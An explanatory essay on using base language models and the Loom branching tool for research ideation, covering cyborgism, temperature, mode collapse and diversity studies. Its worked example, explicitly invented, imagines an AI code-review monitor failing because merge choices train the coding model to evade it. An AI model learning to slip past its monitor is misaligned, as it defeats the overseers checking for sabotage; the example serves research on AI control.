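# Using base models rather than chat models for research ideation

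## What is a base model, and why did the cyborgism writers prefer it?

A base model is a large language model trained only to predict the next piece of a text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as base models, and further training turns them into chat models, which follow instructions and answer questions. Few people use base models directly, but in the early 2020s a small group of writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) came to prefer them for exploring research ideas. They held that base models produce more varied text than chat models, and that a person can steer that variety by choosing among several samples. Their wider proposal is called cyborgism.

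### Prediction, sampling and temperature

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and papers, adjusting its weights so that the token that actually came next gets more probability. Nobody marks which of these texts are true or useful, so the model learns to predict forum quarrels in the same way as physics papers.

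To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The resulting continuation is called a completion. Because each draw is random, the same opening can produce different completions, and a one-word difference early on can make the rest of the text very different.

A setting called temperature, written T, controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives token i the probability p_i, the program draws it with a probability proportional to p_i^(1/T):

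q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At T = 1 the model's probabilities stay the same. Take three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the program picks the most likely token more often. At T = 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T falls towards zero, the program ends up picking the most likely token every time. Temperature never changes the ranking of the candidates, and a high setting makes nonsense more likely along with unusual but sensible continuations.

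### What post-training changes

Post-training covers everything developers do after the prediction stage. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example conversations where an assistant answers well. The model is still learning to predict text, but from a much narrower sort of document. Preference training follows, in which people compare answers and developers shift the model towards the ones people like. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model learns to predict the human ratings, and developers then train the chat model to produce answers that score highly. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

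In the prediction stage, a model does best by matching the whole spread of plausible continuations, so if three answers are about equally common in the data, it should give each about a third of the probability. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model to maximize a score, so it does best by putting its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the runner-up scores only slightly lower.

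Suppose a researcher wants ideas on this question: how might things go wrong when one AI system monitors another? A chat model will answer it, probably with a tidy list that opens with blind spots the two systems share and the chance that they collude. A base model given the bare question may well continue with four more questions, as if on an exam sheet, or with a forum user's complaint that someone asked this last week. Both are perfectly good predictions. So the researcher has to write the opening of a document in which an interesting idea would naturally come next:

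> Minutes of the closing session, workshop on AI oversight. The chair asked each guest for one way that monitoring fails which nobody in the room had yet published on. Dr Okafor, who audited banks for twenty years before she moved to AI, began with a branch where every inspection went well. The trouble, she said, was

The model continues the text from "was". A second sample gives Dr Okafor a different problem, and if the researcher replaces the bank auditor with a specialist in parasites, the suggestions start to come from biology. None of this guarantees a good idea, since dull meeting minutes are also common in the training data.

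### The plan that Kees and janus opposed

The fullest argument for working this way is *Cyborgism*, which the independent AI safety researcher Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous writer janus published on the forum LessWrong in February 2023. The cyborgism writers took their view of language models from janus's earlier essay, *Simulators* (2022). People at Conjecture, an AI safety company, helped develop the ideas, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture coined the word "cyborgism".

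Kees and janus were responding to OpenAI, which had recently published a plan to hand more and more alignment research to AI assistants while people moved into overseeing them. They thought the plan showed a failure of imagination. Just as the first cars were carriages with an engine in place of the horse, an automated research assistant keeps the existing research process and replaces the human with a machine. They also thought the plan was dangerous, because a model that can replace a researcher has to pursue goals, follow a long plan, keep to the facts and behave reliably, and giving a model those abilities means building the kind of autonomous agent that alignment researchers fear. They expected the useful period to be short, since a threatening agent would be close by the time the assistants made a real difference.

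The cyborgism writers argued that a system that only answers questions would still have the problem. Only a small fraction of the possible continuations of a document that opens with a question are correct answers, so making a model try to answer well already means giving it some of the missing abilities.

The cyborgism writers proposed instead to leave the base model as it is and let a person supply what it lacks. From this perspective, each of its four supposed flaws becomes useful.

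Base models do not pursue goals, so their text wanders. This is a defect in an assistant that has to finish a task, but it also means that a small change to the prompt can send the text in a completely different direction, because the model has no preference for the original one. Base models also lose track of long documents. Kees and janus called this short-sightedness "myopic thinking" and pointed out that people have the opposite problem, since a researcher stuck in an unproductive line of thought cannot erase it, whereas a model starts afresh as soon as someone replaces the text in its prompt.

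A base model also has no fixed real-world context. For example, it has no set current date unless the prompt provides one. This lets it write as almost any character and reason from false or impossible premises, both of which ChatGPT tended to resist at the time. The last flaw is high variance, meaning that some completions are good and many are poor.

The case for using base models for ideation rests on the premise that variance is valuable. Kees and janus wrote that reliability is generally about raising the quality of a model's worst outputs. A company selling a chatbot to millions needs that, because each customer may read just one answer and act on it. Someone looking for ideas wants the best outputs to be as good as possible, even if they are rare. A researcher who reads twenty suggestions and keeps one has lost only a few minutes on the other nineteen. This assumes that the researcher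 can tell which one to keep, and whether variance helps in practice is an empirical question.

Kees and janus allowed that models with more goal-directed training, such as RLHF, would probably stay useful. But they objected that such training narrows what a user can get from a model, and that researchers need not accept this loss because they have no public image to protect.

### The safety reason, and who is steering

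The cyborgism writers also had a safety reason, separate from the creative one, which depends on the idea of a simulator. A simulator, in janus's sense, is a model that predicts how a situation will develop, samples from the prediction, updates the situation and repeats. It can continue a story about a schemer or a saint, but it has no fixed character or goal of its own. Kees and janus reasoned that a pure predictor never gives a less accurate prediction to push a text in some direction, whereas an agent's preferences affect its thinking at critical points and coordinate its whole course. When a person works with a simulator, only the person's preferences do this coordinating, so they wrote that the human is in control "because the human is the only one steering".

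A system could satisfy one of these reasons without the other. A developer might one day post-train a chat model to give wildly varied answers, which would satisfy the creative reason but not the safety reason. Or someone might connect a base model to a program that picks the completions automatically, which would keep the variety but remove the person. Kees and janus worried about this second case, because records of how people steer a model are tempting data for automating the steering. They compared it to missile design, where better fins and better aim help up to a point, and after that the obvious improvement is a guidance computer, which moves some of the goal-seeking into the missile.

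Several readers doubted that the person steers even without automation. The AI researcher David Scott Krueger was the most blunt, commenting that nobody knows how to say whether a person retains control over the cyborg they become part of. Kees agreed that this was important but asked whether it was any worse for cyborgs than for other systems with a human in the loop. He said the whole point of the project was to work out how to keep the human fully in control. His reply makes human control, the safety reason for cyborgism, a goal of the research. The post also lists a formal account of agency among the work still to do, and describes a significant risk of building systems in which the human is not the source of agency.

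Another commenter, who liked the proposal, thought the claim about steering was false unless qualified. This reader argued that some steering happens within the model's own contributions, and that characters in a text can pursue goals even if the model generating them has none. janus's account of working with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gives this some support. janus reports being able to take a text anywhere by selection alone, but also that the results seemed to contain far more than janus had put in. For example, when a story produced an operating manual for an imaginary "Loom of Time", janus had neither chosen nor foreseen that it would be a manual.

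A commenter called Flipnash also raised a more personal worry, that when there is no barrier between users' own thoughts and the generated text, they can be hurt by what the characters say. janus was familiar with this state and replied that seeing many completions side by side helped, because it shows how arbitrary any one of them is.

Keeping a person in the loop also slows the work. Commenters brought up Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a machine takes over a share p of a job and does it instantly, the whole job gets faster by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p). That limit is two if the machine does half the job and ten if it does nine tenths. Someone who reads and selects every paragraph keeps a large share of the work, and one sceptic doubted that cyborgism would speed research up by even 50%. Speed matters less in ideation than elsewhere, since a single good idea may justify the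 extra time, but it is a real advantage of the delegated research that Kees and janus opposed.

Kees and janus had treated companies' efforts to train biases out of their models largely as protection against bad headlines. One commenter objected that removing a bias also improves a model's judgement, because a model that asserts, outside any role, that men are doctors and women are nurses has a mistaken picture of the world. The objection is especially strong for ideation, because a person can discard one silly completion out of twenty but cannot select an idea that a shared slant has kept out of all twenty. Chat models do not necessarily have better judgement overall, though, because post-training adds its own slants towards whatever raters liked.

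### What janus got out of GPT-3

The post ends with janus's testimony, which is the closest it comes to evidence of results. janus began in the summer of 2020 with AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that was then the only public way to use GPT-3, and worked with the model intensively for about six months. After seeing the first completion, janus could usually get a far better one by trying a few more times. Frustrated with the game's interface, janus built Loom, a tool that keeps completions in a branching tree.

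janus used base models almost exclusively, mainly davinci and code-davinci-002 from OpenAI. They gave two reasons: selection needs randomness to work on, and the texts they wanted mostly fell outside the question-and-answer pattern that tuned models assume. Even for technical subjects they would place an idea inside a story, a comment thread or an instruction manual and let the text develop it. In this way janus explored new framings and concepts, some of which went into *Simulators*. They generated proposals for training AI systems on human or AI feedback, drafted forum posts from outlines, tested ideas in dialogue with simulated alignment researchers, and had the model write comment sections for unpublished drafts. It became a running joke that whenever a collaborator suggested an idea, GPT had already suggested it to janus days or months before.

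But janus wrote that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" to their alignment research, because the model was still too weak and direct contributions to alignment are hard to make anyway. They claimed to have benefited indirectly, by learning how language models behave over long hours of use. In 2020, for example, janus was writing about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering, about two years before it was widely recognised. The concepts behind *Simulators* also came from this use, although GPT-3 did little to help write it, and janus learned to notice odd behaviour that a casual user would miss. They also expected the skill of steering to carry over to stronger models.

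Nearly all of these benefits are knowledge about language models. They give an alignment researcher good reason to spend time studying a base model, but would matter far less to someone looking for ideas in chemistry. The testimony is weak evidence that base models supply better research ideas, because it comes from one enthusiast, who built the tool, and includes no comparison with a chat model on the same problem. Kees and janus conceded that much of the evidence for cyborgism was anecdotal and that the approach might not work.

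### The statistical case in 2026

By 2026 the field was centred on reinforcement learning, the research that Kees and janus had hoped to avoid. *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, an essay by a researcher in agent foundations (the theory of idealised reasoners), describes the forefront of AI capabilities work as heavily focused on reinforcement learning, which the essayist considers an inherently more dangerous technology. The essay's case for base models, which has little to do with cyborgs, is that they are "the best, most advanced statistical models humans have ever created" and that developers treat them as raw material for chatbots.

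In the essay's example, a user asks ChatGPT for plausible news articles from 2030 and cannot tell whether the results are extrapolated from real news, borrowed from science fiction, or shaped by what raters reward. Raters' preferences would at least not shape the output of a purely statistical model. The essayist calls this a kind of "honesty", in scare quotes, because users know what they are getting.

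Existing base models do not fully deliver it. A base model draws conclusions from the layout of a prompt, and even from what the prompt leaves out, which makes prompting an opaque business. The proposed remedy is to train models on text with explicit labels for author, date and type of publication, so that a user can ask directly for a news article dated 2030. The essayist would also train for consistency between related questions. By Bayes' law,

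P(text | date) = P(date | text) × P(text) / P(date)

so a model that guesses dates from texts, and also writes texts for given dates, should give answers that fit together. Current models can fail at this sort of thing in quite ordinary use. The essayist's brother gave Claude samples of his emails, from which Claude wrote a summary of his style; the emails it then wrote from that summary sounded nothing like him. Even with labels and consistency training, the essayist admits, nobody would know for certain how a model generalises to a year it has no data from.

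The essayist calls the loss of variety "entropy collapse" rather than the more common "mode collapse", because a model can keep every broad type of answer and still lose the variation within each type. The essayist has repeatedly had the same five story ideas from Claude, even after changing the prompt, and notes how often AI-written characters are called Elara. Reinforcement learning is a simple explanation, because if the scoring favours one name even slightly, training pushes the model towards that name. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the base model's probabilities, but they have to balance it against their other training goals, and the essayist thinks it has clearly not been enough. One suggested fix is to train models on tasks where the right behaviour is to vary, such as drawing baby names from a given year at their true frequencies. The essayist knew of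 no research on the names that AI systems invent, but thought base models probably vary them about as well as the average author does.

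## How does one explore ideas with a base model and Loom?

To explore an idea with a base model, a researcher writes the opening of a suitable document, samples several completions, picks one, perhaps changes a few words, and samples again from a point slightly later in the text. In *Cyborgism*, janus calls this "manual iterative rejection sampling". In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing samples and discarding those that fail a test, which here is the researcher's own judgement.

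### Writing the opening

The kind of document largely determines what can come next. People disagree in the comments on a forum post, so a comment thread is good for finding objections. In a dialogue between two researchers, one can ask the question that an expert would be embarrassed to ask. An instruction manual is useful for a half-formed idea because a manual has to list the parts and the operator's first step, even if nobody has built the device.

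Kees and janus also suggest using a base model in the ways people use their own imagination. For example, people can look for a plan's weak points by imagining that it has already failed and asking what happened. Prompting a base model with a post-mortem report on the plan does the same thing.

janus does not fix the number of completions, N, in advance. They keep sampling until one is good enough, which takes fewer than five on average but sometimes a hundred or more. The next branch point is usually no more than a paragraph further on. janus types very little, often half a sentence or a single word, and works it into the model's text without marking off prompt from answer. People who worked this way in 2023 mostly kept the temperature between 0.5 and a little over 1, and found that above 1.5 they usually got gibberish.

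### Two rounds on one question

The following example is invented, completions included. Suppose a researcher returns to the question of how things might go wrong when one AI system monitors another, and writes it as a post-mortem:

> Eighteen months on, here is what we learned from the review system. One model wrote our code and a second model read every change, looking for sabotage. We had all worried that the two would collude. They never did, and the monitor stopped catching things anyway. The reason was

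The researcher samples eight completions. Four of them begin like this:

> 1. that it raised forty alarms a day, and by March nobody opened them.
> 2. that the monitor was the monitor was the monitor was the monitor
> 3. a budget cut. Finance had moved us to a smaller monitor and told no one.
> 4. that we merged whatever passed review fastest, so we kept the code the monitor didn't flag, though nobody had asked the first model to write code that way.

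The first is sensible and well known, the second is stuck in a loop, and the third is an ordinary management failure. The fourth contains something the researcher had not considered, which is that the people do the damage by choosing what to keep. They select it and add a few words of their own:

> The next version trained on our merged code, so

Eight more completions follow, including these three:

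> 5. each version wrote duller code than the last, and the monitor only looked hard at code that surprised it.
> 6. we should have expected it. Hallworth and Pine measured the same thing at eleven firms in 2024.
> 7. we had been training against our own monitor for a year without ever deciding to.

The seventh continuation raises the idea, worth checking, that the company accidentally trains its model against its monitor through its choice of which code to merge. A company that did this deliberately would know that it might be teaching the model to evade the monitor. The fifth suggests a mechanism, which could be tested by planting the same acts of sabotage in code from successive versions of the model and counting how many the monitor misses. The sixth cites a study that does not exist.

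At this point the researcher stops using the model and searches the literature, in case someone has already had the idea. The experiment has to test whether the effect is real, because the model has only produced a plausible post-mortem.

### How much a choice contributes

Choosing one of eight completions supplies at most log2(8) = 3 bits of information, as much as answering three yes-or-no questions. Two rounds supply up to 6 bits, enough to single out one path in 64. If p_i is the chance that the researcher picks completion i, the exact figure is

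H = −Σ_i p_i log2(p_i)

and this reaches log2(N) only when all N completions are equally likely to win. If four of the eight are plainly broken, one of the three bits goes on avoiding them and only two are left for steering.

*Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay mostly about AI illustration, applies the same arithmetic to an image generator. It estimates that each round of choosing the best of four images adds under two bits, and that a typed prompt of about 40 characters adds under 20. These are upper limits, since many of the choices are predictable. On these figures, a short typed phrase can steer as much as ten rounds of selection, so janus's habit of steering mostly by selection looks inefficient. The advantage of selection is that people can recognise good ideas they had not thought of and so could not have typed, such as the fourth completion in the researcher's example.

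Small batches are also more efficient. Choosing one of 100 completions supplies at most about 6.6 bits, while two rounds of choosing one of eight supply up to 6 bits from only 16 completions. This fits janus's practice of branching often and usually sampling only a few completions each time. A very large batch makes sense when the text has to take one particular, unlikely turn before it can continue.

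### Loops, drift and invented facts

Everything the researcher keeps becomes part of the prompt for the next round. Kees and janus point out that the model uses its own earlier text as evidence of what sort of document it is continuing. A mistake makes further mistakes more likely, because documents with one error tend to contain others. Repetition also makes more repetition likely, which is how a completion gets stuck in a loop. In a long session, the earliest text drops out of the context window, the limited amount of text the model can use at once.

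janus saw a lot of drift in 2020. Their simulations of historical figures slid quickly into surrealism, science fiction and psychological horror. The original personalities partly survived because janus protected them, by retrying, cutting short or editing any completion that damaged them.

Drift does fairly little harm in fiction, because a strange turn in a story can seem intentional. In a scientific paper the same turn looks like an error, and the model then predicts the rest of a bad paper. This is a practical reason to explore a technical idea in a story or forum thread and write it up properly elsewhere.

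The only remedy for invented facts is to check them. janus considers invention useful and says that most of their applications "intentionally leverage hallucination". But in an essay that code-davinci-002 wrote with janus selecting among its outputs, most of the links lead to pages that do not exist. The method therefore works best for people who already know the subject well, because they will notice many of the inventions, while a newcomer may have to look up every claim.

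### How Loom works

Loom grew out of janus's attempts to make all this less tedious. In AI Dungeon, janus had to press a retry button and wait 15 seconds for each new completion, and the game had no way to keep several versions of a story. They saved the alternatives in linked Google Docs and, when these multiplied, copied them into a drawing program as a branching tree. Next they wrote a web app that ran many copies of the game at once through automated browsers, which let them compare up to a dozen completions of the same text for the first time. Loom followed when janus got direct access to GPT-3.

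Loom stores a document as a tree. Each node holds some text, and reading from the root to any node gives one complete version of the document. When the user asks for more, the program requests N completions of that version from the model and attaches each one as a child of the node. Branches the user passes over stay in the tree, so the user can return to them later. janus's largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300.

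*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes an early interface of this kind, with one view for reading a single branch and another for the whole tree. Reynolds and McDonell saw a language model as a generator of many possible worlds and the writer as someone who explores them. They also discussed adaptive branching, in which the program adjusts where it branches, and warned against using such a tool passively.

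In the open-source version, socketteer's *loom*, users can edit a node in place, split it, merge it with its parent or move it elsewhere in the tree. They can also attach a memory to a node, which is text that the model receives but that does not appear in the story. Users can click on a token and step through its alternatives.

*First Cloth* (2026) records the first test of Coloom, a newer tool modelled on Loom, with the base version of GPT-4. It includes the probabilities at a real fork. A person typed "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," and the model produced two continuations. The first began with the most likely token, "working" (log-probability −1.88, or a probability of e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.15), and turned into a romance. The second began with "as", which had a probability of about 0.02, and told of a boy, a loom that grows into a computer, and an old woman left increasingly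 alone. The five most likely tokens had a combined probability of only about 36%, so the model would usually begin with a token outside the top five.

The block multiverse view extends this several tokens ahead. It draws each possible token as a block sized by its probability, and divides that block among the tokens that could follow it. The size of a two-token block is the product

P(t1, t2) = P(t1) × P(t2 | t1)

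so the blocks soon become too small to read. When the user clicks on one, the program enlarges it to fill the plot, which amounts to dividing everything inside it by the block's own probability. The user can then extend the plot from there. This makes it possible to find a promising fork before generating and reading whole paragraphs.

### The reader as bottleneck

Loom speeds up sampling and filing completions, but somebody still has to read them. Eight completions of 150 words each take about five minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and a faster model does not shorten that. The Amdahl's law objection applies here. If reading and choosing fill 80% of a session, even an instantaneous model makes the session only 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast.

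The commenter who raised the objection under *Cyborgism* concluded that agents would outcompete people working with simulators. Someone replied that researchers should therefore build tools that keep people in the loop for as long as possible. They accepted that full automation would eventually win, but said nobody yet knew how far human-steered AI could go. Another commenter saw an advantage in the human's slower thinking, because it limits how fast a human–AI pair can think and therefore how fast it can do damage.

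Neither reply makes the reading quicker. Letting a program do the selecting would, but then the person would no longer be steering, and human steering was the point of cyborgism.

### Immersion and lost sleep

Reading generated text for hours also affects the reader. The commenter Flipnash, who tracked branches with the programmers' tool git, described losing the barrier between their own thoughts and the model's. They warned that it is as easy to lose sleep over using a model as over a video game, and that sleep deprivation combined with a model's hallucinations is unpleasant. They added that a model will continue a despairing line of thought as readily as any other. They advised steering towards solutions and getting enough sleep.

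janus agreed with the warning and expected the experience to become both more enthralling and more troubling as models improved. Elsewhere in the discussion they wrote that only psychologically healthy and resilient people should take up cyborgism. Another commenter warned that simulators can be addictive for people trying to escape the real world. janus answered that cyborgism has to rely on people who care more about solving alignment than about escape, and expected most of them to stay on course, partly because the experience is disturbing as well as fun. They also thought the risk differed from that of a chatbot, because a Loom user does not spend hours with one stable character and is less likely to become attached to it. janus did not think that their own long use had harmed them.

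That is one person's account of their own experience, and the remedy janus offered in reply to Flipnash covers only part of the problem. Seeing several completions side by side may well lessen the effect of any one of them, but it doesn't address the lost sleep and may even make it worse, because there is always another branch to open. janus also wrote that they had deliberately designed interfaces to help thoughts and text merge, on the principle that a good interface should be "invisible".

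### Tools since the original Loom

The original program has never been easy to use. In 2023 someone told a frustrated newcomer that the open-source version was old and difficult, and that the newer versions were proprietary or closed to the public. socketteer has described it in notes as unstable and poorly documented. Someone kept working on it for a while, though, since the notes include instructions for Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024.

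*Loom for Obsidian*, a plugin for the note-taking program, is probably the simplest place to start. When the user presses Ctrl and the space bar anywhere in a note, the plugin generates a set number of completions from that point and shows the tree in a sidebar, alongside the researcher's other notes. An unofficial directory marked the plugin as actively maintained in May 2026, which is only weak evidence that it works with current models.

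Other tools suit different parts of the method. Logitloom maps the likely sequences of tokens after a prompt, so it is more useful for studying a fork than for writing a long document. It works with chat models as well as base models. Tapestry Loom draws on both Loom and logitloom, and is a fuller writing interface for experienced users of base models.

Pantheon, presented by Kees and Sofia Vanhanen in July 2024 and filed under *Cyborgism* on LessWrong, reverses the roles. The person writes down a train of thought, and AI characters add short comments and questions. The person has less to read and does the thinking, but loses the close control over the model's text that Loom provides.

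Coloom lets several writers work in one tree and records who wrote each node. Its first tree contains text from a person, GPT-4's base model and Claude. A researcher could have a chat model criticise the base model's ideas in the same tree. This setup also makes it easier to let the chat model choose the branches, which is the step towards automation that worried Kees and janus.

### Which base models are left

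OpenAI has withdrawn the models that janus relied on. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 20 March 2023 that code-davinci-002 would close three days later. This was about a month after *Cyborgism* appeared. The same list also gives 4 January 2024 as the model's closing date, the day davinci closed. OpenAI offered another base model, davinci-002, as the replacement for davinci, then scheduled it to close on 28 September 2026 and recommended small chat models instead. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed davinci-002 among its upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that it closed as planned.

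OpenAI had been moving towards this since at least July 2023, when it labelled its completions API "legacy" and announced that it had no plans to release new models publicly through it. That API continues raw text, whereas the chat API that replaced it takes a conversation as input.

OpenAI never put the base version of GPT-4 on general sale, but it gave access to a limited group of researchers studying alignment or the risks and impact of AI. *First Cloth* records that at least one user still had access on 9 June 2026. Anthropic and Google, the other leading laboratories, sell Claude and Gemini only as chat models, although Google has published base versions of Gemma, its family of small open models.

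Most researchers therefore need a base model whose developer has published the weights. socketteer explains how to run the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on an ordinary computer. At about five bits per parameter it takes up roughly 5 gigabytes. Much larger ones exist:

| Base model | Developer | Released | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405 billion |
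| DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion |
| Kimi K2 Base | Moonshot | July 2025 | about 1 trillion |

All three are larger than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, so a researcher can now download a stronger base model than any janus had in 2020. They are also well over a year old, so their training data doesn't cover recent events. Kimi K2 Base takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at eight bits per parameter, so most people would have to rent servers or find a company that hosts the model. The host must offer raw text completion, because a chat template would present the opening of a document to the model as a user's message.

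## Are base models' outputs really more varied?

In most published comparisons, base models' outputs are more varied than chat models', at least in meaning. The evidence is much better now than when Kees and janus wrote *Cyborgism*. The best-known evidence then was a set of observations about a single OpenAI model, and the usual explanation for them was wrong.

### "Are bugs real?"

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a late 2022 post by janus, compares the base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. "Mode collapse" means that a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers or patterns where many would be plausible. The term comes from work on an older kind of generative network.

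Given the question "are bugs real?", davinci gave widely varied answers. text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there was no one answer, and often gave the next token a probability above 99%. janus first guessed that the model had learned a bland stock reply to controversial questions. That guess could not easily explain the model's continuations of a story about a lawyer hired to represent a Google chatbot. In sample after sample, the lawyer left when the story had barely begun, and OpenAI is unlikely to have trained the model on many stories like that.

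When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The effect depended on the prompt, though. When janus formatted the prompt as a Python session, text-davinci-002 spread its probability more evenly than davinci did.

The most troublesome observation for a Loom user is that text-davinci-002 could return to the same ending after an edit, because steering by small edits only works if the text then goes somewhere new. janus changed an answer about bugs partway through, adding that some people think bugs are real because they "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model continued sensibly from there, then closed with exactly the same sentence as before, that it is up to the individual to decide. janus called such an ending an attractor and found none in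 the base model, even at low temperatures.

### A correction and a failed reproduction

janus had blamed RLHF, and even put it in the post's title. Several sources then told them that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples instead. janus corrected the post and apologised for helping to spread the mistake, but stood by the observations.

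In March 2023 a Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported similar tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The number 97 no longer dominated. Across four random-number prompts, the base model's next-token entropy (H, used earlier for a reader's choices but computed here from the model's own probabilities) was not consistently higher than the other models'. Even the base model, davinci, had the lawyer leave in six of ten samples, but that test used a temperature of only 0.3, which narrows any model's output.

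A commenter replied that next-token entropy doesn't measure sameness of meaning, because a model can have many ways to word each sentence and still write about the same thing every time. The commenter cited an anecdote that janus had heard from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. When Christiano was at OpenAI, people there accidentally trained a model too hard towards positive-sounding text, and its completions ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. The next-token entropy of those stories might still be as high as that of any others.

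The commenter suggested comparing whole outputs with embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The Conjecture author had already tried this and given up because similar completions got very different embeddings. Later researchers had more success with it.

### Why raising the temperature does not help

If post-training only made a model more confident, a user could undo it by raising the temperature. The following example shows why that fails. Suppose a chat model gives one favourite token a probability of 0.99 and nine other sensible tokens 0.001 each. The remaining 0.001 is spread over 50,000 tokens that would make no sense here. The temperature formula then gives these shares:

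| Temperature | Favourite | Nine sensible tokens | 50,000 nonsense tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.4 | 82% | 5% | 13% |
| 1.9 | 18% | 4% | 78% |

At temperatures high enough that the favourite token no longer dominates, the model mostly samples nonsense. At T = 1.9, each of the other nine sensible tokens is still about 300 times as likely as any one nonsense token, but there are more than 5,000 nonsense tokens for every sensible one. No temperature gives those nine tokens a combined probability above about 6.4%. A base model that gave all ten sensible tokens roughly equal probability would provide that variety at T = 1.

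janus saw much the same in practice. At 1.4 text-davinci-002 still gave its stock answer about bugs, and at 1.9 it soon produced word salad. Deleting the favourite token does not work as a general fix either, because sometimes the favourite is the second half of a word and nothing else can follow. Such lopsided probabilities are common in chat models. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites an estimate by Yang and Holtzman that the number of plausible next steps falls from about 12 in base models to about 1.2 after post-training.

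### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks reward unpredictability directly, so researchers can score models on them without measuring meaning. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) used several such tasks to compare the base version of Llama 3.1 with four chat versions, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One chat version was Meta's, and the other three came from different stages of Tulu, an open training recipe.

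West and Potts first asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. 7 was every model's most common answer, but the base models' answers were much more evenly spread. By a standard measure, the chat versions' answers were roughly ten or more times farther from uniform. For the 8-billion-parameter models, West and Potts also raised the chat versions' temperature, as far as 3.0, until each had at least as much next-token entropy as the base model. The chat versions' answers were still less even than the base model's, because much of the extra probability went to tokens that were not valid answers.

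When asked for ten integers in a row, all three chat versions of Tulu at 70 billion parameters used the numbers more evenly than the base model did. They did this by avoiding repeats, as people do when they try to look random. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers usually contain about three repeats, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base model's sequences most often had three repeats, while every chat version's most often had none.

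In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could read its probabilities and played whatever beat its likeliest move. In hide-and-seek, the program searched the likeliest hiding place. The scores below are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
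|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, with preference training | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model was the least predictable in every column, though far from random. The chat versions were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

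The poetry contests are more relevant to finding ideas than the random numbers are. The base model and two chat versions, all at 70 billion parameters, wrote four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, people compared pairs drawn from 15 poems, five per model, and judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate contests. Base-model poems won all four originality contests, none for pleasantness and one for preference. The test is small, but like curation, it selects the best poem in a batch.

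### Following one model through its training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the most detailed account of when the variety disappears. The study uses Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published copies from each stage of training. It compares 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, with 16 samples for each prompt. The tasks range from summaries and mathematics to stories and contested moral questions, but none asks for research ideas.

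To measure variety of meaning, Karouzos and colleagues computed an embedding e_i for each of the K = 16 outputs and averaged the similarity of all 120 pairs:

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ_{i<j} cos(e_i, e_j)

D is 0 when all the outputs mean the same thing, and approaches 1 when they have little in common.

The Olmo developers trained two assistants from the same base model. Think reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. In a third line, RL-Zero, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

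| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On a related measure, the base model's 16 samples contain about 3.4 distinct meanings on average, compared with about 1.8 for the finished assistants. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, below the base model's recommended 1.0. The lower setting reduced the base model's variety by about 11%, so the comparison slightly understates the difference.

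On story prompts, variety of meaning fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in Think, while the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Sixteen stories can therefore differ in wording and still tell much the same story. Part of the rise may come from the base model's loops, which lower its wording score because the score also penalises phrases repeated within a single output.

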